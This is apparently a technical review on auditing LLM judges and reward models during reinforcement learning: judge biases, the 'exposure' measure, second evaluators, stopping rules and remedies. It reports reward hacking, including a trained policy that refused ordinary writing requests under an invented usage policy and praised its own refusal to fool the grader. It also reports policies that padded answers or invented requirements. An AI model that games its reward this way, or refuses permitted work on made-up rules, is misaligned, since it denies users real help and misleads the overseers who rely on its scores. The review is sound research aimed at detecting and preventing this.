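The false-positive rate is also an average, so it can be low even when the judge nearly always accepts one kind of wrong answer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested judges on 471 maths problems with 14 types of empty answer, such as a lone punctuation mark or an opening phrase with nothing after it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one type on 84.7% of the problems, another on 3.2% and almost none of the rest, so its average over the 14 types was about 6%.

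An ordinary test set would not reveal this. The small policy in the study wrote 174,760 answers before any training, and only 19 were of these types. A judge that wrongly accepted all 19 would lose about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Testing for them directly takes little work, because an empty answer is wrong whatever the question, so nobody has to label it. If a judge accepts none of n such answers, its true rate of accepting them is probably below 3/n, or 0.6% for 471 problems.

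### Changing only what should not matter

A team can also look for biases by changing something about an answer that does not affect its quality and comparing the scores. The swap test does this by changing the order of two answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found that formatting biased them far more than order did. On a scale where 0 is no bias, position bias was at most 0.04, while formatting bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. The judges mostly favoured text with markdown, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose.

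Llama and two Gemini models favoured longer versions of an answer, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. Soumik also compared complete answers with truncated ones, because a longer answer can be better if it contains more. The judges preferred the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, so a test of length bias should add words without adding content.

To find false acceptances, the team should run these tests on answers it knows are wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 10 of 200 wrong answers in plain prose, and 34 of the same 200 after a script adds headings and bullet points. The formatting raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 17%, and a policy can learn to add it on any prompt. Removing formatting from right answers would show how often the judge wrongly rejects them.

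The wording of answers needs similar tests. *Play Favorites* (2025) cites evidence that judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, and *CARE* (2026) cites evidence that they over-reward citations, numbers and a confident tone even where these are irrelevant. A team can rewrite a wrong answer in a more confident tone and check whether the judge now accepts it. The wording of the judge's own instructions matters too. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to the prompt among the concerns behind its tool for testing judges.

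Testing whether a judge favours its own model family requires reference labels, because that family's answers may be better. Suppose a judge gives its own family's answers an average of 82 and another family's 74, while people give them 75 and 72. The judge overrates its own family by 7 points and the other by 2, so the bias is 5 points. Balog, Metzler and Qin (*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, 2025) found a related bias in search, where LLM judges significantly favoured rankings by LLM-based systems.

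A judge's preference for particular phrases can change which answer it picks even when all the candidates come from the same policy, because only some of the answers contain those phrases.

Google published advice on auditing judges in October 2026. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company recommends scoring the same output several times, comparing the judge with human experts using a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, and using more than one judge. The comparison with experts would expose the overly lenient judges that Jain and colleagues studied, but none of the three steps would reliably reveal a flaw that affects only answers missing from the test set. Google also suggests giving each criterion to a separate evaluator, so that neat formatting does not raise the score for accuracy.

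### Leniency inside a long list of rules

Judges can also become more lenient when they check many rules at once. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on 500 conversations, using 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Each judge checked every rule in a separate call and also checked all 57 in a single call. In the single call, the share of conversations judged to break a rule changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, and almost always fell.

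In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but flagged none when it checked all 57 rules.

Within a single call, the judges' overall verdicts almost always matched their verdicts on the individual rules, so the change came from how they read each rule rather than from a failure to combine the verdicts. All six judges became more lenient on a safety rule against pursuing goals other than the ones the model was given.

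The overall verdict contradicted the separate checks in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Part of this increase may come from errors in the separate checks. If each check wrongly reported a violation 1% of the time and the errors were independent, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm in 44% of conversations that broke no rules.

The study has no correct verdicts to compare with, and the stricter verdict is not always better. On their project page, Liao and colleagues describe an assistant that urged a slightly drunk user to take the wheel from a much drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B classified this advice as encouraging illegal behaviour when it checked one rule, but as safe when it checked all of them.

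None of the remedies removed the inconsistency. Requiring a verdict on each rule before the overall verdict reduced it for three judges and increased it for two. Training Gemma-4-31B to match its own separate checks lowered its inconsistency rate from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules, partly by stating which ones take priority, changed about 20% of conversations from inconsistent to consistent and 4% from consistent to inconsistent.

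A team should therefore measure the false-positive rate with the exact prompt it will use in training. If it checks each criterion in a separate call during validation but puts the whole rubric into one call during training to save money, it may underestimate that rate.

### Exposure and the first flaw a policy exploits

Even if a judge always accepts some kind of wrong answer, the policy can learn to exploit this only if it sometimes writes such answers. Lyu and colleagues combine the two rates into one measure:

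exposure = policy's rate of producing a pattern × judge's rate of accepting it

They multiply this by the number of answers in a training step, which gives the expected number of rewarded answers with that pattern per step. In one run, 2.13% of the policy's answers merely claimed authority for being correct, and the judge accepted 61% of such answers. Another 0.59% claimed that a proof existed without giving one, and the judge accepted 90% of those. With 256 answers per step, the exposures are

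256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 for the claim of authority

256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 for the missing proof

The missing proof fooled the judge more easily than the claim of authority did, but the claim of authority earned more rewards at the start of training. The policy had begun to exploit the claim of authority by step 60, and it never exploited the missing proof.

In their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on maths problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each answer with the reference solution, and its verdict was the only reward. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded which answers were correct.

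The policy rarely wrote any of the 14 patterns on its own, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on 2,000 correct answers it had written, after replacing some of them with the patterns. They rotated each pattern's share of the examples across three seeds, so that it was 0.3% in one, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. This separated how often the policy wrote a pattern from how readily a judge accepted it.

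The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each and used seven judges. Four judges each had three seeds on hard prompts and three on easy ones (24 runs). The other three judges each had three seeds on hard prompts only (nine runs). The last three runs were controls without seeded patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that type had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

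The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest production rate in only 2, and in 5 it had neither. Doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the number of steps before the policy exploited it.

These 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so being right in all 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs, each with its own fine-tuned policy and only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the patterns so that exposure gave a different prediction from one of its two components, the acceptance rate or the production rate. Exposure was right in all six runs, while the acceptance rate alone was wrong in four and the production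 rate alone was wrong in the other two.

The acceptance rate alone still predicted quite well which patterns the policy would exploit at all. It scored 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The seeding also deliberately separated the two rates. If a policy already tends to write what its judge accepts, the acceptance rate alone might predict the first pattern exploited more often than it did here.

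### Two related judges

Ordinary accuracy was misleading for two related judges. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fine-tuned to check answers. On 1,000 of the policy's answers, half of them correct, the fine-tuned judge had an accuracy of 0.979 and the original 0.933. But on hard prompts, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three seeds and the original in only one.

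The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original judge, and an empty opening phrase on 61%, compared with 37%. Both judges trained the same three starting policies, so the policies cannot explain the difference. The result agrees with *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), an earlier study that checked the same two judges against GPT-4o's verdicts.

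A judge can have both high accuracy and a low false-positive rate. The small judge xVerify-0.5B-I had an accuracy of 0.985 and accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it.

### Why hard prompts matter

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard prompts, which the untrained policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. It had solved the easy prompts in five to seven. Four judges had runs on both sets, giving 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the prompts. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard prompts, and the reverse never happened. Some patterns did not spread on easy prompts despite exposures as high as 9.4.

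The advantages that GRPO calculates help to explain this. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers to a prompt, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7 × (1 − q) / (8 × q))

On hard prompts, the judges that the policy could exploit accepted about 20% of answers early in training, so an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.9. On easy prompts they accepted about 64%, so the advantage was 0.7. A successful trick therefore had more than twice the effect on hard prompts as on easy ones.

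For the policy to benefit from a pattern, the judge must also accept it more often than the policy's normal answers. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time helps on hard prompts, where the judge accepts normal answers only 20% of the time. It doesn't help on easy prompts, where the judge accepts normal answers slightly more often than the pattern. When Lyu and colleagues adjusted exposure for how often the judge accepts normal answers, it predicted even better which patterns the policy would exploit, with a score of 0.993.

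A team should therefore measure exposure on its hardest training prompts, because an average over a mixed set can understate the danger. The hard and easy prompts in the study came from somewhat different sources, which may explain part of the difference in results.

### What the exposure results leave open

The experiment does not show that a policy would discover these patterns by itself. Without seeding, exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted all 14 patterns, about 70 times lower than for any pattern that the policy exploited first. The policy did not exploit the judge in the three unseeded runs, but those runs were short and the policy had only 1.5 billion parameters. A larger policy might find flaws that nobody has listed.

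All the runs used 256 answers per step and no KL penalty. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was the first to become common, but this threshold may not hold for larger batches, where each answer contributes less to the update. Exposure measured on the starting policy predicts only which pattern becomes common first. In some runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it, so a check before training cannot rule out reward hacking that appears only late in training.

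Lyu and colleagues estimated production rates by sampling 4,000 answers from each starting policy on each set of prompts. If a pattern appears in none of the 4,000, its rate is probably below 0.075%, so its exposure is at most 0.19. A team can estimate these rates only for patterns it knows how to detect.

Seeding is unnecessary if the policy already has the habit that a scorer overrates. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why access-control rules allowed or blocked a request. A program could compute exactly which features of the request mattered, so the researchers knew the true quality of each explanation.

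One of the deliberately flawed scorers checked whether the cited features were enough to justify the decision, but not whether all of them were relevant. The starting policy already tended to cite too many features. Over 150 training steps, the scorer's average score rose to 0.94 while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. One explanation from late in training cited eight features where three would have been enough. True quality also fell in all 10 replication runs, and the drop was statistically significant in seven, but its size varied.

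Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested each scorer on explanations they built to be accurate, incomplete, padded or wrong. The flawed scorer preferred the worse of two explanations 21% of the time. A second scorer, which looked only at the final decision, did so 50% of the time, counting ties as half. But the policy soon got full marks from the second scorer for nearly everything, so 137 of 150 steps provided no training signal and true quality hardly changed. The scorer with the lower error rate did more harm because it rewarded a fault that the policy could easily make worse.

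### Blocking a pattern or replacing the judge

A rule that rejects one known bad pattern before the judge sees it did not prevent exploitation in four runs that Lyu and colleagues repeated. In two runs, they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same unblocked pattern as in the original runs. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

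The new outcomes were predicted before training. Predictions based on exposure identified the right pattern in three of the four runs, while those based on acceptance rate identified it in none. In the fourth run, the judge accepted the pattern predicted from exposure 30% of the time but also accepted 26% of the policy's normal answers, so the policy gained very little by using the pattern. A team that blocks patterns by rule should therefore block every pattern that has high exposure, then measure exposure again with the rules in place.

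A stronger judge can help more broadly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training against GPT-4o-mini with training against GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. Training against GPT-4o-mini sharply raised the scores it gave, while the panel's scores levelled off. Training against GPT-OSS-120B narrowed this gap but did not close it.

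A panel of judges can catch more wrong answers if a minority of them is enough to reject one. Jain and colleagues rejected a comment if at least four of their 14 judges did. This rule caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. More than two thirds of the invalid comments still passed, because the judges tended to be lenient on the same ones.

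### Retraining the scorer on its own errors

A team can also search for answers that its reward model gets wrong and add them to the training data. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, propose a method, REFORM, that automates the search. To find false acceptances, REFORM has a model trained on reversed preferences write bad answers, and uses the reward model's own scores to steer that model towards answers the reward model overrates. To find false rejections, it uses the scores to steer a normally trained model towards good answers that the reward model underrates. When the reward model scores a bad answer above a good one, the two become a new training pair with the correct labels.

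Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to 5% of the pairs in two safety datasets, chosen for their likely influence on training, and retrained a Mistral 7B reward model from scratch. Accuracy on 512 unaltered test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset (three pairs) and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other (nine pairs). Retraining from scratch was important, because when they only fine-tuned the existing reward model on the new pairs, its accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, hardly better than guessing.

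The retrained models coped better on average with unnecessary length, repetition and misspellings, but slightly worse with capital letters. However, these tests altered only the preferred answer in each pair, so they measured how often the reward model wrongly marks down a good answer. Measuring false acceptances would have required altering the rejected answers instead.

The search was also weaker at finding false acceptances. It beat simpler methods at finding good answers with undeservedly low scores, but only roughly matched them at finding overrated bad answers. A wider search found more of these bad answers, but the text became less readable. Policies trained with the new reward model wrote answers that Gemini rated as slightly less harmful or about the same, which is encouraging but does not show how the reward model would withstand much stronger optimisation.

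Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that their method finds every flaw. A retrained scorer may also have new flaws, as the fine-tuned judge in the exposure study did despite its higher accuracy. After retraining, the team should therefore repeat the whole audit, including on kinds of wrong answers that it left out of the new training data.

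## Checking the judge while a model trains against it

An audit before training, such as measuring exposure, covers only answers from the starting policy. During the run, the team therefore also needs a second evaluator whose scores never enter the reward. The team should compare this evaluator with the training judge on held-out prompts, read samples, label fresh answers and have a rule for when to stop.

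### Running a second evaluator alongside the judge

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to score each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, they had the policy answer 1,000 questions from a different medical benchmark and graded each answer with both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Both scores rose until around step 240, when Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% and began to decline. GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In a second experiment, on science questions, Sonnet's score fell almost 22 points from its peak. A team watching only the reward would have seen steady progress in both runs.

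The second evaluator can cost much more per answer than the training judge because it scores far fewer answers. Sonnet's price was at least 20 times GPT-4o-mini's. A run that scores 1,024 answers per step for 600 steps scores about 614,000 answers. If the second evaluator grades 300 answers every 20 steps, it adds 9,000 gradings, which at 20 times the price raises the cost of judging by about 29%.

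The second evaluator should come from a different model family. Ideally, it also has evidence that the training judge lacks, such as correct answers, test results or human ratings. Both evaluators should grade the same answers, so that a difference between their scores cannot come from the prompts.

The team should also plot measures that don't require a judge, such as answer length and the share of refusals. In the science run, every answer late in training reached the length limit. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes training on trivia questions in which an accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. A Qwen judge accepted 70% to 80% of the policies' answers before training, so guessing scored higher on average than "I don't know", and the policies learned to answer every question.

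An LLM judge can also mark refusals to answer as correct. In *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), which studies how models retrieve stored information, refusals made up 11% to 65% of the responses the judge marked correct. Correcting for this reversed the ranking of the methods on one benchmark.

### Why a widening gap matters more than its size

The 29-point gap at the start of the medical run may only mean that Sonnet is stricter, so it is not evidence of reward hacking. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that absolute scores shifted systematically when gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4o as the judge. But two training methods caused large drops on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, under both judges.

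A fixed difference in strictness moves a whole curve up or down, but it cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret only the divergence between the curves, not the size of the gap.

A gap can also widen harmlessly if the two evaluators' scales differ. For example, the training judge's score might rise two points for every point the second evaluator's score rises. A real improvement that takes the second evaluator's score from 30 to 40 would then take the training judge's from 50 to 70, widening the gap from 20 to 30. The clearest warning is a fall in the second evaluator's score while the training judge's rises, as in both of these runs.

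Even this test assumes that the second evaluator's errors stay the same as the policy changes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and looked for other evidence. In nearly all the disagreements, GPT-4o-mini accepted a criterion that Sonnet rejected, and answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. But if a policy learned to fool both evaluators, the two curves would rise together.

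### Equal agreement, different policies

This happened in an experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale, reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold evaluator to score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, then fine-tuned Qwen3 models of several sizes as judges to reproduce those scores. The non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately, while the reasoning judges wrote out their thinking first and learned from the gold evaluator's reasoning as well as its scores.

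They measured each judge's agreement with the gold evaluator on 738 answers, using Krippendorff's alpha. They then trained three small policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold evaluator score the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts:

| Judge used as the reward | Alpha | Gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 0.878 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Reward hacking |
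| 8B, reasoning | 0.893 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, but never shown the gold evaluator's reasoning | 0.860 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, but more briefly | 0.860 | Mixed |

The 14B judge with rubrics and the 8B reasoning judge agreed almost equally well with the gold evaluator. Yet policies trained against the 14B judge earned ever higher rewards while their gold scores fell, whereas those trained against the 8B judge improved on both measures. The last three judges in the table also had nearly identical agreement with the gold evaluator, but training against them led to three different outcomes. Alpha could not predict these differences because it was calculated from answers that no policy had optimised for the judge.

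With the reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. The researchers read samples from the strongest policy, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4B reasoning judge, and found that it had learned to deceive the gold evaluator too. It refused the request, invented a usage policy that specifically forbade it, added a fake end-of-answer marker, and then praised the refusal as correct.

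For example, one user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy said that platform rules did not allow it to write essays, and the gold evaluator gave this the top score of 9. More than 100 samples that the researchers inspected used the same strategy. The judge's instructions already said to mark down answers crafted to win a high score. The researchers then rewrote them to target this trick, but the gold evaluator still missed it.

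The trick also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts.

A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It invented requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. The policies trained from Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard, so not every policy learns such a strategy.

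These results do not show that reasoning judges are safer. A judge trained on the gold evaluator's reasoning may also learn its weaknesses, so a trick that earns an undeserved high score from one would earn it from the other. This would explain why the gold score fell when the 8B judge was not trained on that reasoning. A team should therefore not use the model that labelled its judge's training data as its only second evaluator. A person who read a few of these answers would have noticed that the essay was missing.

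### Self-play on school maths

When problems have known solutions, a correctness check can serve as the second evaluator. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used one to audit self-play, in which a model trains on its own verdicts about its answers. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each GSM8K problem and judged them without seeing the solution. DPO then trained it to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

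After two rounds of training, the judge passed 94% of the model's answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, but the model's accuracy was still about 20%. The judge accepted 91% of wrong answers, up from 65%. These answers were neatly laid out and shorter on average than the earlier wrong ones, but they contained arithmetic errors.

Error rates measured before training would have hidden the problem. At the start, the judge accepted 96.4% of right answers and 65.1% of wrong ones. If a team used these rates to correct the final pass rate for the judge's known errors, it would get

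(0.938 − 0.651) / (0.964 − 0.651) = 0.92

and conclude that 92% of the answers were right. It has to measure the rates again on answers from the current policy. Labelling enough of these to find 100 wrong ones would estimate the false-positive rate to within about 9 points, which is precise enough to notice a rise from 65% to 91%.

Accuracy was low because Zhou had deliberately kept the model from reasoning before it answered. This left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. The gap between pass rate and accuracy is

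share of wrong answers × false-positive rate − share of right answers × false-rejection rate

so it can never exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model reasoned step by step on a related set of problems, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap after self-play was only 9 points. The danger is therefore greatest on problems that the policy usually gets wrong, as it was in the exposure experiments.

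The outcome also depended partly on chance. When Zhou repeated the experiment five times with a Gemma model, the judge's pass rate rose sharply in three runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. One run without such a rise is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

When a policy's rubric score rises but its answers get worse, either the judge is misapplying the rubric or the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates the two. To find judge errors, the researchers gave the same answers and rubrics to a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, they calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge all three panel members rejected, weighting each criterion by its importance.

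With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Some of these rejections would occur without any hacking, because a judge's random errors also create new credits, so the rise is better evidence of hacking than the level.

The most common error, in about a third of the cases, was crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. In another fifth, the judge credited an answer that was on the right topic but lacked the specific claim. The mix of errors hardly changed between judges or during training. A team can reduce the first kind of error by splitting compound criteria before the run.

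To find gaps in the rubric, the researchers had the panel compare the trained and untrained policies, both with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

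The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% to criteria that checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content. The policy's answers grew much longer and contained more incorrect claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes a similar flaw in a reward that counted supported claims but gave relevance little weight, so true but irrelevant filler raised the score.

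A second evaluator that uses the same rubric cannot detect what the rubric omits. At some checks, the team should therefore also have people or a strong judge compare the current policy's answers with the starting policy's without seeing the rubric.

### Finding when reward hacking starts

In most runs nobody knows exactly when hacking began, so methods for detecting it are hard to test. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which the flaw in the reward is known. The reward is an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They also tracked the judge's score separately, without the bonus.

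They set the start of hacking at the first step when the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. Hacking occurred in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. In one run, the estimated start ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds, so there may be no sharp starting point.

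Hacking tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps. On an instruction-following dataset, the policy began to exploit a bonus for certain words at step 116. It began to exploit a bonus for self-praise, which was more common in failed answers, only at step 478. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on good answers also reinforces any feature that happens to appear in them.

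They also built a language model agent that estimates when the hacking started, using saved prompts, answers and scores but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut and then narrows down when it appeared. The best version's estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that looked at each step on its own missed the hacking in three of the six runs. People who read samples should therefore also compare them with answers from early in the run. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it does not measure false alarms.

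A general benchmark scored by an LLM judge may not reveal that a policy has learned to exploit its reward. The policy that learned to praise itself on the instruction-following dataset scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, compared with 33.3 after training without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, it scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 without the bonus.

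The start of hacking is not necessarily the best time to stop training. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), hacking began before the period of highest accuracy in 33 of 42 runs. A policy can exploit the judge on some prompts while still improving on others. When the first signs of hacking appear, the team should check more often, but decide when to stop based on quality.

### Setting a stopping rule

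The team should write down its stopping rule before training, so that a rising reward can't influence the choice. One reasonable rule is to stop when the second evaluator's score is below its best value by more than the margin of error at two checks in a row, then return to the best checkpoint. If the change per prompt has a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin is about 2.8 points with 300 prompts and 1.5 with 1,000. The medical run's decline of about 3 points would be hard to confirm with only 300 prompts.

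The top score among 30 checkpoints is probably partly due to luck, so the team should rescore that checkpoint and a few others on new prompts before choosing one.

The evaluator can also drift. *Causal Memory Policy* reports that an LLM judge scored the same 50 responses 20 times at temperature zero, and the resulting accuracies ranged from 0.30 to 0.38. The provider reported seven backend configurations across those calls. To detect such changes, a team can save some answers from an early checkpoint and have the evaluator rescore them at every check. If their average score changes, the evaluator has changed.

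A problem found by reading samples should be enough to stop the run, even if every score is rising, as happened in the refusal case. If a strategy appears in 10% of answers, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing it. At 2%, the chance is only 45%, so the team should also read the highest-scoring answers and those on which the two evaluators disagree most. It should also regularly have people label a random sample of current answers to update the judge's error rates and within-prompt correlation.

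*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a cheaper signal that uses no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the team compares the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more the policy already writes as if it had the rubric. In the four main runs, this measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. Because it depends on the rubric, it probably cannot reveal what the rubric leaves out.

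### When a judge's reward works

Training against a judge can work better than training against an objective check, and does not always end in reward hacking. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that operate a computer through its screen. The usual reward for such agents comes from hand-written rules that check whether the task succeeded. Its judge instead summarises each step as text, then examines individual screenshots for the evidence it needs.

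The experiment covered two policies in three settings: the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and the operating system. Average success on held-out tasks was 29.8% when training used SeekJudge's reward and 26.5% when it used rules, a difference of 3.3 points with a standard error of 1.15. SeekJudge's reward led to the higher average even though rules also decided which test tasks counted as successes. It did better in five of the six combinations of policy and setting.

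The rules' errors may explain much of this. On a benchmark with human verdicts, rules recognised 56% of successful attempts, compared with 79% for SeekJudge, although SeekJudge also accepted more failed attempts. A rule that rejects valid solutions discourages the policy from using them. Screenshots may also make the judge harder to fool, because they record what the software did rather than the policy's description of it.

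The result did not hold for two other model-based judges, with which average success was 24.8% and 24.1%, lower than with the rules. Each setting had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks, and these runs may have been too short for a policy to find SeekJudge's weaknesses.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge whose reward is its probability that an answer is correct. Training on this reward without reference answers worked as well overall as training on the answer key, and the gap between reward and correctness stayed stable. But on 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed, the policy improved less than with the answer key. The judge was again too generous on these hard problems, giving answers an average 28% probability of being correct when only 17% were.

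### Comparing the remedies

Zhou tested several remedies on the wrong answers that self-play had produced:

| Method of judging | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-4B judge | 91% |
| A 14B judge from the same family | 77% |
| The original judge, told to recompute the answer and reject if unsure | 72% |
| Three judges from different families, all of which must accept | 55% |
| The original judge, made to write its own answer first | 1.2% |

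The two changes to the original judge's instructions were tested on 128 problems and the rest on the full test set, but this cannot explain the gap between 72% and 1.2%.

Requiring three judges to agree barely improved on using the strictest one alone. Individually, they accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted 47%, but they tended to accept the same wrong answers, and the actual figure was 55%. Zhou then used the three judges' joint verdict as the training reward. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a fourth judge, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. An ensemble can correct errors that only one judge makes, but a policy can still learn to exploit errors that the judges share.

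A judge that writes its own answer first and accepts only matching answers will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake as the policy. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its error rate, which was about 7% here. When a version that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer was used as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. However, the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so preventing hacking alone did not improve the policy.

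This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that can be matched. When Zhou used judges to pick the best of 16 programs, having the judge write its own solution first reduced the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8B judge. For a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

A stronger judge usually delays the damage from training against it. Among the non-reasoning judges that Liu and colleagues trained, policies trained against larger judges peaked higher and declined later, but every policy was hacking its judge by the end. In the rubric study, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked on an outside medical benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of the run, but the untrained model still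 won the comparison without rubrics.

The evidence for KL penalties is mixed. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths between 0.001 and 0.1 with their 14B non-reasoning judge, and reward hacking occurred at all four. This agrees with the 2022 overoptimisation experiments. However, Laidlaw and colleagues prevented a collapse with a penalty they tuned using the gold evaluator.

Rubric dropout makes the reward itself harder to exploit. At each step, Yang and colleagues removed a random selection of the criteria, the same ones for every answer to a prompt, so that no single trick would always pay. The table shows Sonnet's scores for the 8B policy:

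| | Peak | Average, steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, about half the criteria removed | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria removed | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better policy than continuing to step 600 with dropout, especially on science questions. A team can combine the two remedies, and if it checks only occasionally, dropout gives it more time to notice a decline. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

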